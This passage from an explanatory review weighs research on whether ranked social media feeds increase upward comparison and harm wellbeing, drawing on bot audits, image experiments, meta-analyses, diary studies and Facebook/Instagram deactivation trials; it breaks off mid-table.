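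The evidence on depression fits upward comparison less well. In the 2026 pilot study *Neural emotional processing of personally recommended short-video content and depressive symptoms*, Carole Leung and colleagues compared videos from the TikTok or Instagram accounts of 60 young adults with videos from new accounts that had no viewing history. The participants, mostly female psychology students, watched both sets while electrodes recorded the balance of activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which the researchers used as a measure of negative emotion. *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (epocrates, 2026) summarises the results.

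Participants with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive videos about friendships and romantic partners in their feeds, and more negative and neutral ones. Their brain activity was also more negative while they watched videos from their own feeds, but not while they watched generic videos. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for sex and total screen time. Across all participants, brain activity did not differ between the two sets of videos, and people liked their own recommendations more than the generic videos.

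The depressed participants saw fewer happy couples, though one might expect them to have seen more if feeds mainly harmed depressed users by showing them happier people. They may have compared themselves with other kinds of people, but the researchers coded only relationship videos as positive or negative. The simpler reading is that the feeds matched their users' moods. With 60 participants and no random assignment of feeds, the study can't show whether the mood or the videos came first.

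### Separating what the algorithm chose from what users sought

A user's own preferences could produce some of these differences without any personalised ranking. In *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content* (Hasan, Epping and colleagues, 2025), 838 people used a simulated platform similar to Twitter. Those with more depressive symptoms more strongly preferred posts containing distorted, overly negative thinking. On a real platform, an algorithm could learn that preference and supply more of these posts, so the feed would reflect both the user's taste and the algorithm's response to it.

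Automated accounts let researchers study a ranking algorithm without the influence of a user's own tastes. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal created hundreds of bots on TikTok and programmed them to spend longer on videos about certain topics, such as thinness. The bots soon received far more of those videos. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) describes one bot that lingered on sadness and depression and got a "deluge of depressing content" in under half an hour. Bots have no personal preferences or social contacts, so if two bots differ only in how long they watch, a consistent difference between their feeds must come from the ranking.

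However, Finnish researchers who repeated the experiment later that year found no such "rabbit hole". Recommendations depend on what other users are doing and on each account's past, so nobody can run the exact test twice. Bots also behave unlike people. A bot may pause on every sad video, whereas a person gets bored or hungry. Many bots also use a web browser, although most people use the phone app. These tests can show that viewing time alone can change a feed, but they are a poor guide to how much it changes real users' feeds.

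In 2025, five young people working with the campaign group Accountable Tech each tested a new Instagram Teen Account, a type with extra protections, for two weeks. Four of the five accounts received recommendations of content about body image and disordered eating. Because the accounts were new, the result shows that users can receive such posts without a long history of seeking them. With only five accounts and no comparison group, the test can't show how often this happens or how much the testers' own behaviour contributed.

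Interviews show that "seeking" covers several different things. For *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in the UK aged 18 to 25 who had experience of disordered eating. Some described watching one video out of morbid curiosity and then getting many more, while others began with videos about recovery and ended up with harmful ones. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes a second set of interviews, with 31 adults, some of whom also wanted help with recovery but received diet content. These accounts depend on people's own theories of an algorithm they can't inspect, but they help explain why a count of searches or likes would misjudge what a user was looking for.

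Researchers could match donated viewing histories with users' searches and follows to check whether diet videos reached a user before or after she looked for them. A team led by Munmun De Choudhury at Georgia Tech has begun a four-year study using TikTok archives from more than 10,000 adolescents in the UK, which include what participants watched as well as what they posted, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Researchers launch major study into TikTok algorithm’s impact on teens*. These archives would give a much better picture of ordinary use than bots do, but a user's attention and her feed would still influence each other, and timing alone could not fully separate the two effects.

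To test whether ranking shows users more enviable posts, a platform could randomly give some users a ranked feed and others a chronological feed from the accounts they follow, then compare how enviable the posts in each feed look. The two groups would have the same tastes on average, so any difference would come from the ranking and recommendations. Twitter ran a similar experiment with several million users, but to study political content, not social comparison. It reported in 2021 that its algorithm favoured content from right-wing parties in six of the seven countries it examined.

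Platforms also have records that outsiders cannot collect, including the candidates that their systems considered but did not show. By rating a sample of shown and unshown candidates, a platform could measure the selection effect directly for different kinds of users and replace the assumed correlation of 0.3 with an observed one.

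## What experiments with idealised posts find

Ranking may fill a feed with enviable posts, but this affects wellbeing only if seeing them changes how people feel. Psychologists test whether it does by selecting posts and randomly assigning participants to see different ones.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to look at either idealised posts, such as photos of slim, toned women, or something neutral, such as landscapes. A few minutes later, everyone rates their mood, self-esteem, envy or body satisfaction.

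*Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults* (Castellanos Silva and Steins, 2023) reports an experiment with 226 people, about four-fifths of them women. One group spent three minutes looking at 20 Instagram photos of people who fit current ideals of beauty, including slim, athletic women and shirtless, muscular men. The other group saw 20 photos of people with a range of body shapes, some of whom had acne, visible body hair or a physical disability. Participants rated their body dissatisfaction before and after seeing the photos, and it rose in the first group and fell in the second.

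Comparing ratings from before and after the photos shows that part of the gap between the groups arose because the diverse bodies made people feel better. Without the earlier ratings, readers might have blamed the whole gap on the ideal bodies. Another 61 people started the survey but didn't finish it, which could bias the result if the photos influenced who gave up.

### Six sets of pictures on a phone

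In *Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use moderate upward and downward*, Moreno-Padilla and Delgado-Rodríguez (2025) showed each woman in the study every kind of picture, in one of six orders. They compared her ratings after each set with her own ratings after neutral pictures.

The participants were 327 Spanish university students with an average age of 21, all with active Instagram accounts. The researchers had excluded 17 others who reported a current or past eating disorder. Participants joined a video call, kept their cameras on and used their own phones to open an Instagram profile made for the study. It contained six sets of 15 pictures: two of food, one of neutral objects, and one each of thin, fit and plus-size young women. Each picture stayed on screen for six seconds.

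The researchers chose the thin and plus-size pictures by asking 35 other students to rate 53 candidates from 1 to 9 for how close each woman was to the ideal female body. They kept the 15 highest-rated pictures, which averaged 7.5, and the 15 lowest-rated, which averaged 3.7. They removed captions and hashtags because a slogan like "love your body" could have its own effect.

After each set, participants rated their satisfaction with their bodies from 1 to 10. They also rated their desire to eat, how pleasant and how arousing they found the pictures, and how much in control they felt. The food pictures and the question about eating were there to disguise the purpose of the study, which participants believed was about perceptions of food and photos of women. At the end, they reported how much they used Instagram and how often they compared themselves with the influencers they followed.

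The table gives the change in body satisfaction relative to the neutral objects, in points on the ten-point scale. The last two columns are calculated from the study's statistical model for women one standard deviation below and above the average in how much they compare themselves with influencers.

| Pictures | Average woman | Compares less | Compares more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin women | −0.85 | −0.51 | −1.19 |
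| Fit women | −0.77 | −0.47 | −1.07 |
| Plus-size women | +0.63 | +0.37 | +0.89 |

Pictures of fit women lowered body satisfaction about as much as pictures of thin women, even though people often post pictures of fit women to encourage exercise. Body satisfaction rose after the plus-size pictures, which suggests that the drop didn't come from looking at just any woman's body. The neutral pictures couldn't test this because they showed objects.

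Women who compared themselves more with influencers reacted more strongly in both directions. By contrast, Moreno-Padilla and Delgado-Rodríguez found no sign that the amount of Instagram use made a difference, whether measured in minutes per day, accounts followed or posts per week. Screen time alone would therefore be a poor guide to who reacts badly to such pictures. However, participants answered the questions about influencers after seeing the pictures, and those who felt worse may have been more likely to say they compare themselves a lot.

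The participants also found the pictures of thin women more pleasant than those of plus-size women, by about half a point on a nine-point scale, even though the pictures of thin women made them less satisfied with their own bodies.

The paper reports a difference of 1.45 SD between the effects of thin and plus-size pictures, which would be very large for this field. But the SD here seems to measure the variation within each woman's own ratings, which is much smaller than the variation between women, so the figure can't be compared with effects from studies that compare separate groups.

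### Results across many experiments

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison*, McComb, Vanman and Tobin (2023) combined 118 effects from 48 experiments with 7,679 participants. Every experiment assigned people at random to separate groups, and the overall effect of upward targets was −0.24 SD. It varied somewhat by outcome:

| Outcome | Effect in SD | 95% confidence interval |
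|---|---|---|
| Body image | −0.31 | −0.41 to −0.22 |
| Self-esteem | −0.21 | −0.31 to −0.10 |
| Depression and anxiety | −0.21 | −0.34 to −0.09 |
| Subjective wellbeing | −0.19 | −0.27 to −0.11 |

The experiments in the third row measured how depressed or anxious people felt at that moment, not whether they had developed lasting symptoms. Too few studies measured envy to give it its own row, so the researchers counted it under subjective wellbeing.

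Single experiments are often too small to show which outcomes change. In *Social comparison on Instagram, and its relationship with self-esteem and body-esteem*, participants felt worse about their bodies after upward comparison, but their self-esteem did not fall. *Is Fitspiration the Healthy Internet Trend It Claims to Be?*, a pilot study with British students, found that exercise-themed pictures lowered self-esteem and mood but not body satisfaction. In the pooled data, both outcomes fall by modest amounts that a small study could easily miss, which may be why these two results seem to contradict each other.

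Control groups that saw worse-off people do not seem to have inflated the overall result. The effect was smaller in studies with these controls (−0.16 SD) than in those with neutral controls (−0.27 SD), although one would expect seeing worse-off people to exaggerate the harm. McComb and colleagues call this surprising. The two sets of studies may have differed in other ways. For example, those with neutral controls may have measured body image more often, where effects are largest. Some neutral pictures may also have improved people's mood.

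Publication bias is a more serious concern, since journals may be less likely to publish small studies that find nothing. One statistical test showed signs of such bias and another did not. Adding estimated results for nine apparently missing studies reduced the overall effect to −0.18 SD. That effect would move the median person to about the 43rd percentile, compared with the 41st without the adjustment.

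The experiments cover a narrow range of people. The average participant was 22, three-quarters were female, and most lived in the United States or Australia. McComb and colleagues found no differences by age or gender, but the data included few men, teenagers or older people, so they could easily have missed some. They also excluded studies of clinical groups, such as people with eating disorders. The average effect is therefore weak evidence about the users whose feeds seem to contain the most diet and body content.

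Surveys find a much stronger relationship. *The association between social comparison in social media, body image concerns* (Bonfanti, Melchiori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies with 55,440 participants. People who compared themselves with others online more tended to have more concerns about their bodies (a correlation of 0.45), more eating disorder symptoms (0.36) and a less positive body image (−0.24 with positive body image).

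Bonfanti and colleagues pooled associations, which may arise partly because people who worry about their bodies have more reason to check them against other people's. The two meta-analyses also look at different things. Experiments change what people see, and some participants will look at a picture without comparing themselves at all, while the surveys measure the comparing itself. So these correlations don't establish that experiments miss much of the harm by capturing only a few minutes of it.

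### When upward comparison helps

Upward comparison usually leads to contrast, but it sometimes inspires people. *Instagram inspiration* (Meier, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, with 270 and 408 participants, that used nature and travel posts. More positive, polished posts led to stronger upward comparison. Stronger comparison was linked to more benign envy, which makes people want to improve their own position, and through that envy to more inspiration and higher wellbeing. The second experiment was preregistered and produced the same pattern. In an earlier survey of 385 Instagram users, *The positive side of social comparison on social network sites* (Meier and Schaefer, 2018) also found a link between comparison, benign envy and inspiration.

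The experiments provide better evidence than the survey, but only about how posts affect envy, because they randomly assigned the posts people saw and not the amount or kind of envy they felt. Someone already in a good mood may respond to a photo of a beautiful beach with both a friendlier kind of envy and more inspiration, without the envy causing the inspiration. Even if polished posts improved wellbeing through inspiration, they could have lowered it in other ways, so they may not have made people happier overall. Meier and colleagues conclude only that inspiration may briefly improve wellbeing.

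Another person's success probably has to seem attainable to inspire people. In *Inspiration by Role Models*, 200 people saw a success story on social media and were more inspired when the person in it was similar to them. Optimistic participants were more inspired because they thought the goal was more attainable. This fits the theory, but optimism was a trait participants already had, so making a goal look easier might do nothing for a pessimist.

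Noon and Meier (2019), in *Inspired by Friends*, found that the relationship between comparison, envy and inspiration on Instagram depended on how similar teenagers were to the people in their network.

*Testing Age Similarity As a Moderator of Emotional Responses to Upward Comparisons* (Grubbs and Henniger, 2024) found that comparisons with fitness influencers made participants envious but did not motivate them to exercise, and it made no difference whether the influencer was close to them in age. This is the most direct test of whether the woman who recently joined a gym would benefit from following a fitness influencer of her own age, as the earlier findings might suggest. It was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than a full paper. Age may also be the wrong kind of similarity to test. A beginner might care more about whether the influencer started from the same point, or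 has a job that leaves as little time for training.

Perceived control may help explain why travel posts inspire people while pictures of bodies tend to discourage them. Someone who envies a trip to Portugal can save for one, but changing one's body takes years of work and may not succeed. Moreno-Padilla and Delgado-Rodríguez cite earlier work in which upward comparison felt better to people who thought they could control the gap between themselves and the other person. In their own study, pictures of thin and fit women lowered participants' sense of control by about 0.9 points on a nine-point scale. The scale measured how dominant or dominated participants felt in general, not whether they thought they could get fitter, so the result supports the explanation only loosely.

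The travel findings also complicate experiments on body image, because several use travel pictures as the neutral condition. If such pictures inspire people, the control group may feel better than it would have after looking at pictures of furniture, making idealised bodies seem more harmful than they are. This would matter most for mood, since a picture of a beach has little obvious connection to body satisfaction.

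Whether influencers do more harm than peers is less clear. *Is (Disordered) Social Networking Sites Usage a Risk Factor for Dysfunctional Eating* describes an experiment by Brown and Tiggemann in which pictures of celebrities and of attractive but unknown peers both lowered women's mood and body satisfaction, while travel pictures did not, so the effect does not require fame. Real friends may have an even stronger effect, since upward comparison was more powerful with close connections in the older research that Gerber and colleagues reviewed.

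This seems to conflict with the finding that similar people are more inspiring. Both may be true if a comparison with a similar or close person feels more relevant, which strengthens whichever reaction follows. Seeing a friend get fit may encourage a woman more than seeing a stranger do it if she thinks she could do the same, but it may hurt more if she has tried and failed.

### From a few minutes to months of use

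These results apply to ordinary use only if the pictures in experiments resemble what people see in their own feeds. Researchers usually choose strong examples and show them one after another, whereas a real feed might put a fitness influencer between a recipe and a video of a dog. Users can also scroll past a picture in half a second, which participants cannot do in a study that shows each one for six seconds.

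A smaller number of the experiments that McComb and colleagues pooled asked people to use their own social media accounts as usual. Their effects did not differ detectably from those of experiments with selected posts, which is some reassurance that the findings apply to ordinary use. But a person's own feed contains news, arguments and advertisements as well as upward targets, so a similar drop in mood doesn't show that comparison is the cause.

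Participants might also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. A woman who has just seen 15 thin women and must then rate her satisfaction with her own body could easily guess the hypothesis, and many participants are psychology students. Moreno-Padilla and Delgado-Rodríguez argue that nobody could have guessed their more complicated predictions about influencers and Instagram use. That is reasonable, but participants could still have guessed the basic result, that thin bodies lower satisfaction and plus-size bodies raise it. When McComb and colleagues rated the quality of the 48 studies, blinding of participants was among the lowest-scoring items. Moreno-Padilla and Delgado-Rodríguez recommend physiological measures for future work, which would be harder for participants to adjust to suit the researchers.

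The biggest gap is time. Most experiments measure how people feel within minutes, and a drop that disappears by dinner would matter much less than one that builds up. Suppose each daily session on Instagram lowers someone's mood by d, and a share c of any drop remains when the next session begins. After many days, the drop at the end of a session settles at:

long-run drop = d / (1 − c)

With d at 0.2 SD, roughly the size found in experiments, the result depends almost entirely on c. If nothing carries over, the person feels 0.2 SD worse after each session and recovers before the next. If half carries over, she ends up 0.4 SD below her normal level after each session and is still 0.2 SD below it when she next opens the app. If 90% carried over, she would end up 2 SD below normal after each session, or at about the 2nd percentile if she started at the median. Daily use is very unlikely to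 do this to most people, so for them the effects must either fade fairly quickly or weaken with repetition.

If the effects only fade, a heavy user could still spend much of the day feeling slightly worse. If people get used to idealised pictures, long-term users might barely react to them. In the study of 327 women, the most active Instagram users reacted about as much as the least active, which is weak evidence against people getting used to the pictures. It is weak because women who found the app most upsetting may already have stopped using it, and time on Instagram is a poor measure of how many idealised bodies someone has seen.

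Few experiments last longer than one sitting. *Is (Disordered) Social Networking Sites Usage a Risk Factor for Dysfunctional Eating* describes one by Casale and colleagues, in which participants viewed real Instagram profiles of attractive people of their own sex for a week. Men did not become less satisfied with their bodies, but women did, so for women the effect did not wear off entirely with a week of repetition. However, people use Instagram for years, and the researchers told participants what to view. In ordinary life, someone who feels worse every time she sees a certain influencer can unfollow her, or might look for more.

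The long-term effect also depends on what people would do if they weren't scrolling. Participants in the control group look at landscapes or objects for a few minutes, but the woman at the gym might otherwise spend that time with a friend, or watch a television show full of people as fit as the influencer.

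## Comparison in everyday use: evidence from logs, diaries and surveys

Researchers have studied how often people compare themselves with others outside the laboratory and how long any bad feeling lasts. They have matched surveys of Facebook users to records of what those users saw, and have asked people to keep diaries for weeks or months.

### How often people compare themselves on Facebook

In November 2018, Burke and colleagues surveyed 37,729 Facebook users in 18 countries and matched their answers to server records of their activity over the previous four weeks. Earlier studies mostly relied on people's often inaccurate memories of what they had done online.

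The average respondent scored 2.4 out of 5 for how often they compared themselves with others on Facebook, about halfway between "rarely" and "sometimes". Some 41% did so rarely or never, and 7.5% did so often or always. Teenagers scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than adults. Women and men did not differ overall.

The survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it missed anyone who had left because comparison made them miserable. But respondents had 52% more friends than typical users, and people with more friends compared themselves slightly more, which may have raised the average a little.

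### What frequent comparers see

The activity records show how the feeds of people who compare themselves often differ from other people's. The table gives the difference in comparison that went with an increase of one SD in each measure, among people of the same age, gender and country who had similar numbers of friends and spent similar amounts of time on Facebook. (The rows for friends and time control for the other factors.)

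| Measure of Facebook use | Difference in comparison (SD) |
|---|---|
| Number of friends | 0.10 |
| Share of positive words in posts and comments seen | 0.09 |
| Share of posts seen with at least 20 likes or reactions | 0.06 |
| Share of posts seen that came from people, not organisations | 0.05 |
| Share of posts seen from people within a year of one's own age | 0.04 |
| Share of time spent looking at profiles | 0.04 |
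| Total time on Facebook | 0.02 |
| Share of negative words in posts and comments seen | −0.07 |

All of these associations are small. A feed one standard deviation more positive had about 50% more positive words, and that difference would move the median person only to about the 54th percentile for comparison. However, the software measured positivity only from English text. It would miss a photo of someone's stomach muscles with no caption, so the true association with enviable posts could be stronger.

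The associations run in roughly the directions theory predicts. People compared themselves more if they saw more posts by people of their own age, and if those posts were cheerful and popular. Total time mattered very little. Burke and colleagues had also expected acquaintances to prompt more comparison than close friends, because users know less about acquaintances' troubles, but the mix of the two made no difference.

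These figures, like Meta's later study of teenagers who felt bad about their bodies, do not establish the direction of causation, because people prone to comparison may choose more successful friends. Burke and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, think causation probably runs both ways.

### Posts that people remember

Survey respondents also reported whether a Facebook post had made them feel worse about their own lives in the past two weeks. About 20% remembered such a post. Of these, 29% had felt "quite a bit" or "a great deal" worse. The feeling lasted less than half an hour for 34% of them, but a day or more for 37%.

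Across the whole sample, about 7% of users remembered a post from the past fortnight that had bothered them for at least a day. Someone who opens the app daily would still feel some of this at her next session. Typical comparisons may not last this long, though, because people are more likely to remember the ones that hurt most.

Many of those who felt worse had mixed feelings. Almost a third (31%) were very or extremely happy for the person who had posted, and this happiness was almost unrelated to how bad they felt about themselves. Only 45% wished they had not seen the post. If Facebook had removed every post that made someone feel worse by comparison, it would have removed many that the viewer did not regret seeing.

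These answers do contain a claim about cause, because respondents attributed the feeling to the post. They may be right, but someone who was already having a bad day might blame the post she was looking at. The same caution applies to the internal Facebook research that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021. In one slide, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure included only girls who already had such issues, and it relied on their own judgment of Instagram's effect.

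### Differences between countries

Country is a stronger predictor of how often people compare themselves with others than age, gender, number of friends and time on Facebook combined. In a companion paper using the same survey, Cheng and colleagues found that country accounted for 7.6% of the variation in comparison, and the other four factors together accounted for 4.4%. Average comparison scores ranged from 1.80 in Germany to 2.71 in Vietnam and India, with the United States at 2.30.

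Statistical checks suggested that the questions measured much the same thing in every country, which makes it less likely that people in different countries meant different things by "sometimes". Reverse causation is also less of a concern here than in other studies, because comparing oneself on Facebook rarely affects which country one lives in. But countries differ in so many ways that the survey can't show which differences matter.

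Men and women showed no overall difference in how much they compared themselves with others, because differences in opposite directions across countries cancelled out. Men in India compared themselves about 0.30 SD more than women did, while women in the UK compared themselves about 0.25 SD more than men did. Women tended to compare themselves more, relative to men, in countries where they made up more of the workforce. This may be because people with jobs have more colleagues to compare themselves with, or because men who are their family's only earner feel more pressure to provide. One Indian man described working overtime because his wife had seen other people's lifestyles on Facebook.

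Cheng and colleagues also interviewed 39 people in India, Mexico and the United States who had recently felt worse after comparing themselves. Many in India believed that others posted to make people jealous, which nobody interviewed in the other two countries mentioned. One woman in Mexico attributed the many likes on an acquaintance's posts to the acquaintance's big family, making the correction for the friendship paradox that participants in the laboratory game failed to make. Seeing highly liked posts was associated with more comparison in both India and Mexico, but the link was about half as strong in Mexico.

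With so few interviews, these are only possible explanations. But the survey is a good reason not to generalise from experiments in which mostly young women in the United States or Australia looked at pictures of bodies. A similar experiment in India might do better to start with how men compare themselves with others on money.

### Following the same people from day to day

A survey like Facebook's compares different people, but a diary study can compare the same person's days of heavy and light use. Age and personality are the same on both kinds of day, so they can't explain the difference.

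Irmer and Schmiedek (2023), in *Associations between youth's daily social media use and well-being*, asked 200 German children aged 10 to 14 to fill in a questionnaire every evening for two weeks. They reported how much they had used Instagram, TikTok and YouTube that day, how they felt, and whether other people seemed happier, prettier, more popular or otherwise better off. The table gives the associations both ways, in standard deviations.

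| Association | Between children | Within a child, from day to day |
|---|---|---|
| Social media use and upward comparison | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Upward comparison and positive self-worth | −0.61 | −0.26 |
| Upward comparison and positive mood | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Social media use and positive self-worth | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| Social media use and positive mood | −0.31 | −0.03 |

Every association was weaker between one child's days than between different children. On days when children used more social media than usual, they had a slightly stronger impression that others were better off and liked themselves slightly less, but their mood was not detectably different. How they felt was much more closely tied to comparison than to social media use.

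Irmer and Schmiedek estimated that comparison accounted for a little over a third of the daily link between social media use and positive self-worth. This estimate assumes that social media use leads to comparison and that comparison lowers self-worth. The diaries can't test either assumption because the children answered all the questions in one sitting each evening. A girl whose classmates ignored her at school might go home, watch TikTok for longer, feel that everyone else was more popular and dislike herself, even if TikTok contributed to neither feeling.

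The questions also covered impressions from the whole day, both online and offline. They measured whether others seemed better off, and a child could have that impression without comparing herself with anyone in particular.

### Whether mood or comparison comes first

Researchers need to survey people more than once a day to tell which events came first. Tibber, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Social Comparisons in Online and Offline Contexts*, sent 114 Chinese undergraduates a short survey five times a day for 21 days and received 10,277 responses. In each survey, the students reported how much they had compared themselves in the past hour, online and in person, with people who were richer, more attractive or more famous. They also reported comparisons with people who had closer relationships, helped others more or had more say over their own lives.

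The researchers predicted that comparing wealth, looks and fame would be linked to lower wellbeing. They tested whether answers in one survey predicted changes by the next, usually two to four hours later. Students in a worse mood went on to make more comparisons of every kind, online and offline. But comparing themselves online with richer, more attractive or more famous people predicted slightly better mood and slightly less loneliness at the next survey.

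The second result is easy to overstate because both effects were tiny, at about 0.03 on a standardised scale. The model also estimated 90 links over time between different measures, so four or five would have passed the usual significance test by chance even if none were real. The finding that bad moods come before comparison is more convincing because it appeared for all four kinds of comparison. Tibber and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Faelens and colleagues in which feeling insecure predicted comparison about two hours later, but comparison did not predict later insecurity.

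Good moods also predicted more comparison of wealth, looks and fame. The researchers suggest that people look to others to make sense of strong feelings of any kind, an idea close to Festinger's original theory.

These results don't contradict the experiments in which idealised pictures make people feel worse. Tibber and colleagues discuss a two-step theory, in which comparison first hurts automatically and people then reason themselves into feeling better. If people feel worse for only 20 minutes, an experiment could detect the change but the next survey could miss it. However, in Tibber and colleagues' data, students who had compared wealth, looks or fame online in the past hour felt no worse during that hour, so the study supports only the second step.

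A third factor could also explain why bad moods come before comparison. An exam the next morning could make a student anxious at four o'clock and lead her to compare herself with better-prepared classmates at six. The evidence over longer periods is also unclear. Irmer and Schmiedek describe a study of 10- to 16-year-olds in which problematic social media use predicted more upward comparison later on, but the increase in comparison did not predict worse mental health a year later.

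### Different teenagers, different platforms

The longest of these diary studies, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), covers 100 days. Each evening, 479 Dutch teenagers aged 14 to 18 reported how long they had spent on their three main platforms and rated how happy they felt, how satisfied they were with themselves and how close they felt to their friends. Together they completed 44,211 diaries.

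On days when participants used social media more, all three ratings were slightly lower on average. An extra hour and a half of use went with happiness ratings roughly one point lower on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers also estimated the association for each teenager separately and counted it as an effect if it was above 0.05 or below -0.05. More social media use was associated with less happiness for 64% of the teenagers, more happiness for 11%, and little difference for the rest. An earlier study, which asked teenagers several times a day about the past hour, found a negative effect on wellbeing for only 28% and a positive one for 26%.

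These percentages are less precise than they seem. Each teenager completed about 92 diaries, and an association calculated from so few days has a margin of error of about ±0.2, four times the cut-off. The statistical model makes the estimates more stable by pulling them toward the group average. But that average was −0.08 for happiness, already past the cut-off, so a teenager whose diaries showed no clear association would tend to be placed in the negative group.

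It is also uncertain whether the same teenagers remain vulnerable. *Changing or stable?* compared the effects estimated for individual adolescents in two periods of study. The correlation was 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.05 for closeness to friends. Either young people's reactions change a great deal, or the estimates are too noisy to identify who is vulnerable. A platform that tried to protect vulnerable users using one month's data would often choose the wrong ones.

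The differences between platforms are clearer. The table gives the average association within the same person for an SD of extra time.

| Platform | Happiness | Satisfaction with oneself | Closeness to friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

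Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that TikTok, YouTube and Instagram do worse partly because they are full of idealised images that prompt upward comparison, while people use Snapchat and WhatsApp mainly to message friends. But the study did not measure comparison, and its YouTube results fit this explanation poorly. If comparison were the main reason, we would expect Instagram to do worst, yet its associations are weaker than YouTube's on all three measures.

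The last column suggests a simpler possibility, that time on a platform may partly reflect what kind of day it was. A teenager with no plans may watch a lot of YouTube and feel distant from her friends, while on a day when she is arranging to meet them she will send more WhatsApp messages. The researchers did not control for what else happened each day.

### Comparison and symptoms of mental illness

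Researchers find much stronger associations when they ask the same people about both comparison and symptoms. *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens* (Laws, 2026), a Newsweek article, describes a study of more than 4,000 Norwegian adolescents with an average age of 14. The study, which Geir Scott Brunborg and colleagues published in October 2026, covered five aspects of social media use: comparison, passing time, seeking support, hostility toward others, and hostility from others.

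Comparison was the strongest predictor of every condition in the study. It accounted for 20% to 26% of the variation in symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety and social anxiety, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5. For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of angry and defiant behaviour, the figure was 6% to 9%. Hostility from others was the second strongest predictor, accounting for 3% to 6% of the variation. Passing time on social media had no independent association with any of the conditions.

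The Facebook study found far weaker associations than the Norwegian study because it related what people saw to how often they compared themselves with others, whereas the Norwegian study related comparison to how people felt. Taken together, the results may mean that a person's feed has only a modest influence on how much they compare themselves, and that people who compare themselves a lot tend to be anxious or depressed. The Norwegian study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether the comparison or the distress came first.

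Gloomy people might also inflate the association by giving negative answers to every question. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem because clinical raters decided which participants had a mental health condition. The data came from a nationally representative survey of 3,340 people aged 11 to 19 in England in 2017. Those with conditions such as anxiety and depression reported more comparison on social media than those with no condition. Those with conditions such as ADHD spent more time on social media but did not report more comparison. Participants were asked only whether they compared themselves with others, so the measure of comparison did not include feeling bad afterwards. Here too, it is unclear whether comparison worsens mental health or poor mental health leads to more comparison.

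Time spent on social media again seems, by itself, to be a poor guide to wellbeing. A Swedish study that followed adolescents into young adulthood found no link between time on social media and later mental ill-health (Karolinska Institutet, 2026). It measured use in 2017, before TikTok became popular, and did not cover younger teenagers.

How strongly someone reacts to comparison may matter more. In *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, Irmer and Schmiedek (2026) used data from the same 200 German children, who had also answered questions about depressive symptoms before and after the two weeks of diaries. On days when others seemed better off, some children's moods fell sharply and other children's hardly changed. Those who reacted more strongly had more negative moods on average, and children with more negative moods had a larger increase in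 depressive symptoms. Reacting strongly to social media use itself predicted neither average mood nor the change in symptoms.

The researchers calculated the reactions and the average moods from the same diaries, so they can't show that one led to the other. Two weeks is also a short time to detect a change in depression. Experiments that pay people to leave a platform can establish cause more firmly, but participants give up messages, news and videos along with the comparisons.

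## What happens when people leave Facebook or Instagram

Diary studies can show that people feel worse on days when they scroll more, but not how they would have felt without the platform. To find out, researchers can run a deactivation experiment, in which they pay a randomly chosen group of users to leave and compare them with users who stay.

The economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow set the pattern for later work in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They advertised to 1.9 million Facebook users and randomised 2,897 of them. Leaving Facebook helped people more if they had felt worse to begin with, and those who left reported spending more time offline. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reused much of this design in a study about 20 times as large as any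 before it.

### How the experiment worked

In late summer 2020, Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of a random sample of American adults. People who clicked learned about the study and said how much they would have to be paid each week to deactivate their account. Those willing to do it for $25 a week could enrol.

| Stage | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
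| Clicked on it | 673,388 | 319,271 |
| Agreed to deactivate and enrolled | 43,249 | 42,658 |
| Entered the main analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |

The main analysis included only people who had used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day, because leaving would change little for lighter users.

The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and offered the other 73%, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first week. The control group was larger because its members cost less. Because the control group also left for a week, everyone went through deactivation and knew they were in a study about it, which gave the groups less reason to answer differently or drop out at different rates. The final survey asked about the past four weeks, which began a week after the control group returned.

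Participants could still use Messenger and WhatsApp. They could return to Facebook or Instagram at any time, but they would lose the payment, and Meta's records showed who had returned. During the five weeks when only one group was being paid to stay away, 15–20% of that group used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the control group.

People who go back make the effect of leaving look smaller. But dropping them from the analysis would undo the random assignment, because someone who is having a bad week may be more likely to log back in. The researchers instead kept everyone in their original group and scaled up the difference:

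effect of staying away = (average of deactivation group − average of control group) / share of normal use that the payment removed

That share was 0.87 for Facebook and 0.89 for Instagram. An estimated effect of 0.060 SD for Facebook therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.052 SD between the groups as assigned. The estimate applies only to people whom the payment induced to leave. It assumes the payment affected people's feelings only by keeping them off the platform. An extra $125 might itself make some people happier, which would make leaving look slightly better than it is.

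### What six weeks away did

Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into an index of emotional state. The table shows how much each measure improved, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
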